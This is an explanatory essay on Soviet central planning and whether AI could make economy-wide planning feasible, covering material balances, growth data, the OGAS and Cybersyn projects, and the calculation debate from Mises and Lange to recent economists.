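# Central economic planning and AI systems that optimize whole societies

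## How Soviet planning worked and how it performed

Under central planning, one authority decides what an economy produces and who gets the inputs, instead of leaving these decisions to trade between owners. The Soviet Union ran its industry this way from 1928, when the First Five-Year Plan began, until shortly before the country collapsed in 1991. Its leaders set the goals, a planning office in Moscow worked out what those goals required, and factories received production orders and entitlements to the materials. The system turned a mostly rural country into an industrial and military power. It also left people queuing for shoes, and growth slowed badly in its last two decades.

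Economists have long disagreed about why Soviet planning failed. A powerful AI might succeed at the same job if the planners failed because they had slow computers and poor data. But if they failed because of problems with knowledge, incentives and aims, more computing might not help much, and an AI could repeat their mistakes faster.

The AI at issue is one system, or a few acting as one, that sets production goals and assigns resources across an economy. Most business uses of AI fall outside that definition. A supermarket chain that uses a model to order milk plans only for itself. Rival chains place their own orders, suppliers can refuse, and a chain that orders badly loses customers to one that orders well. Thousands of such models could run in one country without anybody deciding how much milk the country should have. The Soviet comparison starts to apply when the rivals disappear, or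 when a few systems make decisions jointly. It applies even if a minister still signs the orders, provided the minister approves whatever the system proposes.

An optimizer is a person, institution or program that searches for the option that scores highest on a stated measure, called its objective. People can rarely measure what they want, so they settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes how Soviet planners measured steel tube output by weight, as a proxy for usable tubes. Thick tubes were easier to make, so factories made those, and thin tubes were always in short supply.

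### One year's plan

The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, was at the top of the hierarchy. The government's council of ministers and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, were below it, followed by the industrial ministries. Each ministry had administrations for particular branches, such as metals or wool, and the enterprises were at the bottom. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs the annual planning cycle of the 1930s from formerly secret files.

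Planning for each year began in June or July of the year before, when the central authorities set a few control figures, or provisional targets for the whole economy. The Politburo could have specified which goods it wanted at this stage, but it mostly didn't. It set and divided the investment budget, fixed grain collections, and otherwise dealt in totals such as the gross output of heavy industry. The most detailed instructions that Markevich and Gregory found are for the last quarter of 1936. They cover industrial output in rubles, the number of rail wagons to load each day (91,000) and the supply of vodka, but not grades of steel or types of machine.

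Gosplan, with about 700 specialists, turned these totals into a longer set of control figures for the ministries by autumn. Each ministry divided its figures among its administrations, which bargained with their enterprises. Enterprises then reported back up the hierarchy what they could make and what inputs they would need. Managers tended to understate their capacity and overstate their needs, partly because a good year tended to bring a higher target the next. From October to December, Gosplan and the finance ministry haggled with the ministries over the results. The government approved the national plan in late December or early January, usually with a few changes to Gosplan's draft, and final targets were then sent down to the factories.

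Metal producers often started the year without output targets and were still waiting for them in February and March. In 1937, most did not get their plans approved until August or September. In the meantime they worked from provisional agreements, which almost any superior could change. Halfway through the second quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised one steelworks' output plan for that quarter by 30 percent.

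Officials could contest their targets, but the process was slow. In 1935, officials in the Gorky region asked for their timber target to be cut from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, giving a lack of horses as one reason. A commission that included the chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner refused the cut but gave the region 50 more tractors. Markevich and Gregory estimate that thousands of such petitions arrived every quarter, so few can have received that much attention.

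The routine had changed surprisingly little by the 1970s. Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* (1982) draws on his almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan. Work now started earlier, with control figures in the first quarter of the year before the plan took effect and a draft plan in the second and third. He describes the exchange as one and a half iterations, in which figures went down, drafts came up, and targets went down again. Gosplan often changed the totals after the drafts had left the factories, so an enterprise could receive final targets quite unlike its proposals and have no further round in which to respond. During the last weeks, ministers came to Gosplan day after day with diagrams and tables to ask for more resources.

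Soviet production plans changed throughout the year. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a digest of books by the economists Alec Nove and Peter Rutland, cites a survey of 95 enterprises in which production plans were amended an average of 1,554 times a year. It also quotes the economist Eugene Zaleski, who compared plans with results over two decades and thought the economy was better described as "centrally managed" than as centrally planned.

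### Balancing steel

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table comparing the expected supply of one good with its planned uses. In *Material Balances*, Susan Linz writes the condition as an equation: current output plus inventories plus imports must equal the demands of industry, households and exporters. An invented example shows what happens when the two sides are unequal. Suppose the ministries bid for these amounts of steel, in millions of tonnes.

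| Sources of steel | Amount | Uses of steel | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 50 |
| Imports | 2 | Coal mining | 30 |
| Drawn from stocks | 3 | Construction | 25 |
| | | Exports | 10 |
| **Total** | **105** | **Total** | **115** |

Steel is 10 short, so Gosplan orders the mills to raise output from 100 to 110. Planners work out the inputs this requires from norms, which are fixed amounts of input per unit of output. Suppose a tonne of steel takes one tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel for rails, pit supports and machinery. (The second figure is far too high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The mills now need 10 more of coal, and the mines need 2 more of steel to produce it, so steel is short again, this time by 2. Making that steel takes another 2 of coal, which takes another 0.4 of steel, and so on. Each addition of steel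 is a fifth of the one before, so the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5. Steel output therefore has to rise to 112.5 instead of 110, and coal output also has to rise by 12.5.

With two goods this takes a minute, but real steel mills also need ore, electricity, firebricks and rail wagons, each of which has its own suppliers. If every good draws on 20 others, the first round of corrections affects 20 balances and the second up to 400. By the third round, the corrections could reach every balance Gosplan kept. In Nove's example, quoted in "Merchants and Mechanics", expanding Siberian oil production requires pipe, a railway and workers' houses. These require steel, which requires ore, coal and transport, and eventually more oil.

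According to Said, planners working by hand against a deadline typically adjusted only the direct suppliers, not the suppliers' suppliers. In the example, they would order 10 million more tonnes each of steel and coal. No table would show the missing 2 million tonnes of steel, and some mine or machine works would discover the gap when a delivery failed to arrive.

Planners could close a balance more quickly by cutting somebody's allocation. Linz notes that when a good was scarce, they withheld supplies from low-priority sectors, usually the ones closest to consumers, rather than raising the price. *Material Balances Under Uncertainty*, a theoretical study of Soviet-type planning, treats these sectors, along with reserves, as a cushion for errors. Shortages in these sectors were less likely to spread. Cutting the steel for coal mines creates a coal shortage that affects other industries, while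 cutting the steel for saucepans affects only households, because factories don't need saucepans as inputs.

The norms were also unreliable. In the 1930s, the head of supply at the heavy industry ministry described giving 100 units to one administration and 90 to another, then swapping the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. "You see, we do this on the basis of feel," he explained, in a record that Markevich and Gregory quote.

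The method also gave planners no way to rank the hundreds of plans that might balance. It had neither market prices nor the calculated "shadow" prices that Soviet mathematicians later proposed, so it could not show whether the last tonne of steel would do more good in a tractor or a bridge. Strictly speaking, Gosplan was a weak optimizer, because it searched for a consistent plan and stopped when it found one or ran out of time. The factory manager was closer to a textbook optimizer. He was under orders to reach a plan target, and Linz reports bonuses of up to 60 percent of the monthly wage for reaching it.

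Soviet planners drew up far fewer material balances than there were products. P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning* reports that Gosplan balanced 1,943 items in 1973, covering 70 percent of industrial production, and Kushnirsky counts more than 2,000 for the 1981 annual plan. Merchants and Mechanics, following Rutland, puts the total at just under 30,000, probably because that figure includes balances from the ministries and the state supply agency. Nove counted about 12 million distinct products, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. Even with 30,000 balances, there were about 400 products for each one. Planners grouped millions of products into broader categories and left millions of others out of the balances.

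### The growth record

The Soviet economy grew fast for about four decades, excluding the war years. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reproduces the following estimates, in percent per year. Productivity here means the output growth not accounted for by growth in labour, capital and land.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
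| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Growth in capital explains much of the growth in output shown in the table. The country kept adding machines and buildings rapidly, but after 1970 these additions raised output by less and less. Estimates of productivity growth vary. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts it at only 0.6 percent a year in the 1930s and 2.8 percent in the 1950s, followed by a long decline to below zero in the 1980s. By these estimates, productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, well after Stalin's industrial drive began.

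Totals of this kind also don't show what it was like to work in the system. According to Rutland's figures, as reported in Merchants and Mechanics, managers spent about half their time hunting for supplies. More than 70 percent of output went into making other goods, so one late delivery could idle several factories. Enterprises protected themselves by hoarding materials and making their own parts, sometimes even screws. In one comparison, repair staff made up 38 percent of the workforce at a Soviet engineering plant and 11 percent at an American one. The Soviet plant had more repair staff partly because poor inputs and equipment caused frequent breakdowns, and partly so that it could make its own components.

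Innovation was weak, at least outside the military. The number of new inventions that Soviet industry adopted each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, and the economist Vladimir Kontorovich, whose work Allen cites, found that most of the decline was in civilian industry. One of the main makers of gas pipeline compressors had a satisfactory 10-megawatt model by the mid-1970s but never produced a reliable 25-megawatt one. The most successful large Soviet compressor was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

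The economic historian Robert Allen nevertheless thinks the usual verdict of failure is too sweeping. He compares the Soviet Union with countries that were about as poor in 1928, not with the United States, and finds that only Japan did better up to 1970. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, he also estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Earlier scholars had concluded that none of the economy's gains reached private households.

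To find which policies produced the growth, Allen built a model of about fifty equations and changed one policy at a time. National output in 1928 was 200.9 billion rubles. With the investment pattern of the 1920s, and with firms hiring only workers whose output covered their wages, 1939 output in the model is 240.6 billion. Shifting investment toward heavy industry raises it to 290.3 billion. Giving firms output targets, and credit to meet them even at a loss (the "soft budget constraint"), puts idle rural workers into jobs and raises output to 348.3 billion. Forcing the peasants into collective farms, which Allen calls a human catastrophe, adds only another 5 percent. Actual output in 1939 was 344.9 billion. The results suggest that planned industrialization and Stalin's violence in the countryside were separable, though the model's fit does not prove that its alternative histories are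 right.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached a much harsher verdict. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. This doesn't directly contradict Allen, who covers a different period and asks how fast a poor country grew. Easterly and Fischer ask how much growth the country got for what it put in, and Soviet investment was high, reaching about 35 percent of output by 1989. Nintil's ranking, which doesn't adjust for investment or education, puts Soviet growth from 1950 to 1989 at 61st among 148 economies. That rank is poor for a country investing a third of its income, though it would be respectable for an average one.

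Economists disagree about why Soviet growth slowed. Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet industry had unusual trouble substituting machines for workers. When a country runs out of spare workers, extra machines help only if each worker can run more of them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is often estimated at about 1 in rich market economies. Easterly and Fischer's estimate for the Soviet Union was near 0.4, low enough that each new ruble of capital added less output than the last. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found an error in their estimates that changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still supported their conclusion.

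Allen thinks the low figure is an illusion. In his account, the machines could have replaced workers, but planners put them in the wrong places. He writes of the later decades that "the plans were implemented; the problem was that they did not make sense." In steel, Soviet planners spent heavily on refitting old mills and on remote Siberian mines, while Japan built nine new steelworks on the coast. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in the Soviet iron and steel industry grew by 55 percent, while output grew by 10 percent and employment by 9 percent.

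The archives are full of late plans and constant amendments, but Markevich and Gregory found that investment was the one thing the Politburo set consistently. Moscow could decide to keep old steel mills going for another twenty years, even though it could not control which grade of steel a mill rolled in May. If Allen is right, a few very large decisions at the top mattered more after 1970 than millions of small miscalculations below, and faster arithmetic would not obviously have prevented those decisions.

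### Why the record does not settle the question

The effect of scarce computing power on Soviet planning is hard to isolate, because the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship with state ownership and an economy organized to prepare for war. A clean test would need an otherwise identical country with good computers, and none existed. Most countries that copied Soviet planning also copied much of the rest of the system, so comparisons with them do little to separate the causes.

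Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, set out to fill a gap in the national accounts between 1913 and 1928, a period that included a world war, a revolution and a civil war. Some of the growth after 1928 may have been a damaged economy returning to its earlier path, in which case crediting all of it to planning would overstate what planning achieved.

The slowdown has too many possible causes to attribute it confidently to any one. Military spending rose from 12 percent of output in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s, according to CIA estimates cited by Allen. It also drew engineers away from civilian work, and Allen attributes no more than about half of the slowdown to the arms race. Vinokurov and Gurjyanov instead blame politics, tracing a 12.2 percent lag in output per head to a break around 1962, when the leadership abandoned plans to give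 regional economic administrations more independence. Planning institutions were much the same in 1965 as in 1975, so they cannot by themselves explain why growth dropped when it did. But a constant flaw can do more harm as circumstances change, since choosing which old factories to close is harder than moving idle farm workers into new ones.

The effects of dictatorship are especially hard to separate from those of planning. A study that Markevich and Gregory cite found that the Politburo allocated cars and trucks in the 1930s on political rather than economic grounds. One could blame that on central allocation, which let a few men decide who got the vehicles, or on dictatorship, because nobody could vote those men out.

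The Soviet Union also never gave computing a fair trial. Planners in the 1970s still did thousands of calculations by hand. Kushnirsky reports that computers let Gosplan work out the demand for rolled metal from more than 9,000 products instead of 2,500. That was still a tiny fraction of the 12 million products. Someone who thinks computing was the bottleneck can therefore fairly argue that the Soviet Union never removed it.

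Three explanations for the problems of Soviet planning therefore remain plausible. The computation view is that planners had a workable method but too little computing power and data to carry it out. The knowledge view is that planners cannot get some of the knowledge they need, because people produce it only by buying, selling and competing in markets. The target view is that planners chose faulty targets and rewarded people for hitting them, whether or not the results were useful.

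## The case that planning failed for want of computation

The computation view holds that central planning required more arithmetic than human planners could do. With fast machines and good figures from the factories, Gosplan's planners could have traced each correction through the whole supply chain, instead of stopping at the direct suppliers, and then compared the finished plan with alternatives. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, lists human planners' inability to handle so much data and calculation among the main reasons twentieth-century planning failed.

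The argument predates the electronic computer. It came out of the calculation debate, a dispute over whether an economy can allocate resources rationally without markets for capital goods, the machines and materials that firms use to make other things. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 by arguing that such an economy could not. He reasoned that if the state owns every lathe and copper mine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices, and a planner cannot tell whether a bridge is worth the resources it uses.

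### Lange's two answers

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 in "On the Economic Theory of Socialism". He accepted that planners need prices but denied that prices have to come from trade between owners. As Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* explains, Lange and his fellow socialist Abba Lerner borrowed from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who had pictured a market as an auctioneer who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand for every good. Lange gave the auctioneer's job to a planning board.

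In his scheme, households still choose what to buy and where to work. The board sets prices for capital goods, and the managers of state enterprises take those prices as given. They must use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until the cost of making one more unit equals its price. The board then raises the prices of goods in shortage and lowers the prices of goods in surplus.

In the invented steel balance, planned uses came to 115 million tonnes and supply to 105 million. Lange's board would only raise the price of steel, rather than order more steel and then correct the other balances. If each 1 percent rise leads users to ask for half a million tonnes less and the mills to offer half a million more, a 10 percent rise closes the gap at 110 million tonnes. The mills then order more coal, so coal runs short, and the board raises that price too. Nobody on the board has to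 know how much coal a tonne of steel takes, because the mill managers know it and order accordingly.

Critics had said that a socialist planner would need to solve millions of equations. Lange answered that households and managers would solve them through their ordinary decisions, as they do in a market. The planning board could also pursue a different outcome from the market's. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) summarizes the socialist economists' case as the claim that planners could carry out the same calculations as a market without having to assume that the market's result was the best one for society.

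Gosplan never worked like this. It issued quantities and treated prices mainly as a bookkeeping device, so its failures are weak evidence against Lange's scheme. The scheme has an obvious practical trouble, though, which is that trial and error takes time. While the board gropes for the right price, real factories wait for steel. And for a specialized machine that a plant orders once in twenty years, there may be no second trial. (Friedrich Hayek, Mises's former student, had a deeper objection, that much of the necessary knowledge could never reach the board at all.)

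By the 1960s Lange thought technology had solved the problem of delay. In "The Computer and the Market", an essay from the end of his life, he proposed solving the equations on an electronic computer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", a phrase quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*.

Lange was more careful in the essay than that line suggests. He allowed that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected planners to keep using markets for some purposes. He saw the computer's greatest advantage in long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because a steel mill lasts for decades. If Robert Allen is right that the most costly Soviet mistakes after 1970 were investment decisions, Lange was right to focus on investment. A computer could have compared refitting the old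 mills with building new ones on the coast. But someone would still have had to propose the coastal mills as an option, and the Politburo would have had to accept the result.

### Planning without prices

Lange used computers to find prices, whereas the computer scientist Paul Cockshott wanted to use them to plan production directly in natural units, such as tonnes and metres. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* treats the market as a slow computer. Its basic step is a change in price, which happens only after factories have produced too much or too little and can take months or years. Resources and demand change in the meantime, so the calculation never finishes.

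Cockshott argues that a planning office, unlike a market, can hand its calculations to a machine. He estimates that the fastest computers of his day were about a hundred billion times faster than hand calculation, and notes that no other technology had improved by anything close to that. He doesn't claim that Soviet-style planning offices were faster than markets. Officials passing draft plans back and forth may well take longer than a market does to settle, and the one and a half iterations that Kushnirsky described are consistent with that.

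Cockshott blames the Soviet difficulties on missing or poor data, backward computers, and a wasteful way of writing down the problem. Planners used a giant table with a cell for every pair of products, although most products have nothing to do with each other. Alec Nove had quoted a Soviet economist who thought the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine. Cockshott replied that planners could balance a million-product economy on existing machines if they recorded only the inputs each product uses.

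With the economist Allin Cottrell, he turned this into a general case for socialism in the book *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). In their scheme, workers earn credits for hours worked and spend them in shops, which set prices so that the goods in stock just sell out. The planners compare each price with the hours of labour needed to make the product. If coats sell for 12 credits and take 8 hours to make, the planners order more coats. The planners therefore continually learn what shoppers want from what they buy, and send instructions to the factories that make cloth, dye and sewing machines.

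In his own paper, Cockshott takes a list of desired outputs as given and does not ask how anyone arrived at it. He also assumes that planners effectively control all the means of production and that each industry combines its inputs in fixed, known proportions. Soviet planners had neither that much control nor reliable data on those proportions. Better computers would have helped them only if someone had first collected honest figures.

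### Two unfinished networks

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, championed computerized planning in the Soviet Union. In 1962 he proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities. According to Cosmos Institute, US officials were worried enough that the CIA set up a special task force.

The historian Benjamin Peters tells the story of the network in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The project, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS, was to have three levels: a main computing centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Enterprises would update their output and stock figures as these changed, so planners could work from current data instead of waiting for paper reports to pass up through the ministries. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace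 cash, but officials told him to drop the idea.

Glushkov estimated that the network would cost at least 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and promised that it would save several times as much. The project spent most of the 1960s in committees. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, fought over who would control the network. When the Politburo considered the plan in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition. Glushkov recalled that Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights and music on and off and the hens laid more eggs, and suggested that the country start with things like that. The Politburo approved computers for separate ministries and enterprises but left out the national network that was supposed to connect them. Many of the resulting systems could not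 exchange data.

Those who blame a lack of computation can cite OGAS as evidence that the Soviet Union never really tried computerized planning. Critics answer that the ministries blocked the network to protect themselves. Control over its own figures was a ministry's main advantage in bargaining with Gosplan, and a live network might have exposed hoarded metal and idle machines. If the critics are right, the planning system partly caused the shortage of computing, so it is hard to treat that shortage as the root cause of the system's failure. Peters describes Soviet agencies competing with one another much as private firms would, while the American state paid researchers to cooperate on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

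A firmer leader might have overruled Garbuzov. But the factory managers who understated their capacity on paper forms could have typed the same numbers into a terminal. The country also had some money for electronics. According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, Nikita Khrushchev backed a Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, yet the country collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

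Chile made a smaller attempt in the early 1970s, when its socialist government invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help design Cybersyn. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes how factories would send production data to a central network and planners would follow the economy from an operations room full of screens. The builders had little more than telex machines and a mainframe. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex links to find out where supplies were short and which trucks were still running. Pinochet's coup ended the project the next year, as APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) recounts. Cybersyn was mostly a warning system that alerted managers to abnormal factory figures. It never calculated a national plan, so we can learn little from it about whether one would have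 worked.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The most developed recent argument about AI and centralization comes from mathematical economics. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own productive assets once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. They use the property rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because no contract can cover everything. When something happens that the contract left out, the owner decides what to do with the asset, which strengthens the owner's position when the parties divide the money.

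One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. A manager can team up with headquarters, but the two managers cannot team up without it.

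Let *v* be what a little extra effort by one manager adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. Two numbers alter this amount:

- λ, the coordination gain, is 1 or more. If headquarters controls both cafés and can run them together, her effort adds λ*v*.
- α, local autonomy, lies between 0 and 1. If she owns her café and works without headquarters, her effort adds α*v*.

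In a third of the possible orders the manager arrives last, and her effort adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth of them she joins headquarters before the other manager turns up. Here her effort adds λ*v* under central ownership and *v* if the managers own the cafés. In the remaining half she arrives before headquarters, so her effort adds α*v* if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

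λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager working alone could achieve half of what she achieves with headquarters (α = 0.5), central ownership is sure to yield more when joint control makes her effort more than two and a half times as productive. If she could achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough. Central ownership can also yield more when λ is below the threshold, because headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

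The model does not yet include local knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and only its manager can have that knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with one manager it can use only that manager's café. That part of the calculation then has no gain from coordination, while the manager still loses the independence that ownership gave her. Local ownership now always yields more than ownership by headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer this as a formal version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

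They argue that AI invalidates the assumption that the knowledge has to stay with the manager. AI can turn paper archives into searchable data, and it can pick up tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or figures, from recordings of skilled people at work. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, for example in fraud detection. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

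AI also enlarges what headquarters can process. Suppose there are *N* similar local assets and headquarters can handle only *K* of them, with coordination gains only on those *K*. Central ownership then yields more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 assets, the thresholds are:

| Local autonomy (α) | *K* = 10 | *K* = 50 | *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.02 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
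| 0.5 | 15.10 | 3.02 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 19.18 | 3.84 | 1.92 |

When α is 0.5, doubling headquarters' capacity from 50 assets to 100 halves the threshold, from about 3.02 to 1.51. A headquarters that can handle only a tenth of its assets would need a very large coordination gain to meet the condition. This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary.

Some of the simplifications are severe. Every combination of assets brings the same gain λ, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption. And if headquarters owns an asset it cannot process, this part of the calculation gives no value to the manager's work with headquarters on that asset. In real hierarchies, production can continue without headquarters processing every detail. Gosplan had no balance for most Soviet products, yet factories still made them because ministries and managers sorted out the details among themselves.

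The bigger difficulty in applying the result to a planned economy is that the model concerns ownership by firms. A café chain can tell from its sales whether the cinnamon buns were worth the flour and the baker's time. The model likewise takes the value of output as given, so it does not answer Mises's question of how to value capital goods without a market. In the model, no one lies and headquarters can have any knowledge that becomes transferable, whereas Soviet managers had good reasons to keep what they knew to themselves.

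Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons why AI might not centralize everything. People may keep an advantage in jobs that depend on dexterity or reading faces, and in rare situations with little data. Very idiosyncratic tastes are also hard to predict. Even an economy run entirely by AI systems might leave many decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel. A trading program or a drone may have milliseconds to react, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would have gaps too, so a local system might need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

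Law could hold back centralization even where it would be profitable. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge. AI could even favor decentralization in some cases. If it makes the expertise of headquarters available to every café, independent cafés become more viable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralization overall, because they think the exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy. They cite the growth of large American retail chains as early evidence, and they worry that concentrated economic power will also concentrate political power.

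### The argument in 2026

Economists and lawyers had been asking for some years whether AI could revive central planning. Acemoglu (2023) wrote that even if Hayek was right to favour decentralization, AI may have changed the situation. The Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang went further, calling AI "for the first time, a real alternative" to market signals because it can manage complex systems by processing huge amounts of information through feedback loops (quoted in Robson and Tosi, *AI and Political Economy*).

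Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, brought the idea to a wider audience in August 2026. In the extract published in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that if AI fulfils at least part of its promise, it could serve the planned economy that many people dreamt of in the twentieth century, which was "never remotely realistic" until now. He observes that most people expect AI to produce a more intense form of capitalism and argue only about the remedies.

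Sandbu's planner would start by collecting prices and quantities from vast numbers of transactions. It would then go beyond prices, "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost", as quoted by Streetwise Professor. This is bolder than the earlier proposals, since Lange kept prices for everything and Cockshott and Cottrell kept them in the shops. Streetwise Professor objects that the planner would lose its source of data, because the transactions it learned from would no longer take place once an AI allocated the resources. A planner could keep some of that data by leaving consumers free to shop, as Lange did, but it would still have no record of what competing firms would pay for a machine tool.

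*The Economist* reported on similar ideas in China the same month. Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, a Russian state media summary of that report and related coverage, describes Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, who argue that advanced AI could match supply to demand where Gosplan could not. Its example of the Soviet problem is tinned seaweed, which planners ordered in bulk in 1981–85 because it was cheap. Hardly anyone wanted it, and the tins ended up stacked in pyramids. A modern forecasting system might well have predicted the poor sales. But shop assistants could already see that the tins weren't selling, so the planners also lacked a way, or a reason, to act on what shop staff knew.

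In Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, describes other Chinese economists who are enthusiastic about AI. These Marxists expect robots to cut the labour needed for production to almost nothing. Goods would then be so plentiful that their exchange value would collapse, and people could take what they need. Planning mistakes would matter less, since a wasted batch of shoes would have taken very little labour to make, but planners would have no better way to calculate a plan.

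Chen Yuyu, an economist at Peking University, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. In DoNews' *价格理论的复归* ("The Return of Price Theory", 2026), he argues that AI lowers the cost of making products and trying out new ones, which increases the number of possible products, including those nobody has yet tried to sell. Chen thinks prices will therefore matter more, because there will be more to find out about which products people want and what they will pay.

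## The case that a planner cannot have the knowledge markets produce

Chen's view that people need prices to find out what is worth making goes back to the start of the calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek both used it against central planning, and later writers often treat their arguments as one. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, a socialist, wrote in the *New Yorker* in 1990 that Mises had been right. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the passage, in which Heilbroner credits Mises with arguing that no planning board could gather enough information. That is closer to Hayek's argument, since Mises thought that even a well-informed board could not tell a cheap way of making something from an expensive one.

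An AI planner might answer Hayek's argument without answering Mises's. Better data helps against Hayek's argument, at least up to a point. It helps much less against Mises's, because the planners he describes may have plenty of data and still have no way to add it up.

### Mises and the railway

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) describes a socialist state where people still use money and exchange consumer goods, so a teetotaller can trade away his ration of drink. He even grants that the planners may know exactly which consumer goods people want most. Only land and capital goods cannot be bought or sold.

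His main example, in the part of the essay that *The Mises Reader* reprints, is a new railway. Suppose engineers propose two routes between the same towns, with these invented requirements:

| | Tunnel route | Valley route |
|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Labour (hours) | 4 million | 3 million |
| Farmland (hectares) | 200 | 900 |

Engineers can confirm that a railway could run either along a valley or through a tunnel, but not which route costs less. The valley route saves 10,000 tonnes of steel and a million hours of labour but takes an extra 700 hectares of farmland, and weighing these against each other requires a common unit, which prices provide. With steel at $500 a tonne and labour at $10 an hour, the valley route saves $15 million before counting the land. If farmland costs $10,000 a hectare, the extra land comes to $7 million and the valley route is cheaper.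 If winegrowers have found that the valley suits vines and have bid the land up to $30,000 a hectare, the extra land costs $21 million and the tunnel is cheaper. The railway company can choose the cheaper route without knowing why the land price rose.

Mises admitted that market prices leave out some losses. A company planning a waterworks would not count the beauty of a waterfall it spoiled, except perhaps as lost income from tourism. He thought people could weigh such a loss directly, because no long chain of production lies between a waterfall and the person admiring it.

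His argument has three premises:

1. To choose between methods of production, planners must compare the costs of different inputs in one unit.
2. Only trade between private owners produces prices that supply such a unit.
3. Under socialism nobody trades capital goods.

Ludwig von Mises concluded that socialist planners could not tell which production methods were economical, because he believed only trade could supply a common unit for comparing the resources each method used. To overcome this objection, a powerful AI would have to find such a unit without trade.

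Many socialists proposed valuing goods in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example in which product P takes 8 hours of labour and two units of a raw material, while Q takes 9 hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, so both products count as 10 hours. But P uses twice as much of the material, and if that material is scarce, a count of hours leaves out part of what society gives up to make P. This is a problem for Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme, in which planners compare shop prices with hours of labour.

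Cottrell and Cockshott also question whether planners need a single unit at all. *Socialist Fantasies*, an article on the economics website Econlib, quotes them on the butterfly, which finds nectar efficiently, apparently without reducing its choices to one number. They suggest that a large neural network could do the same for an economy. But programmers usually train a neural network by scoring its outputs, so they would still need a measure of which outputs were better.

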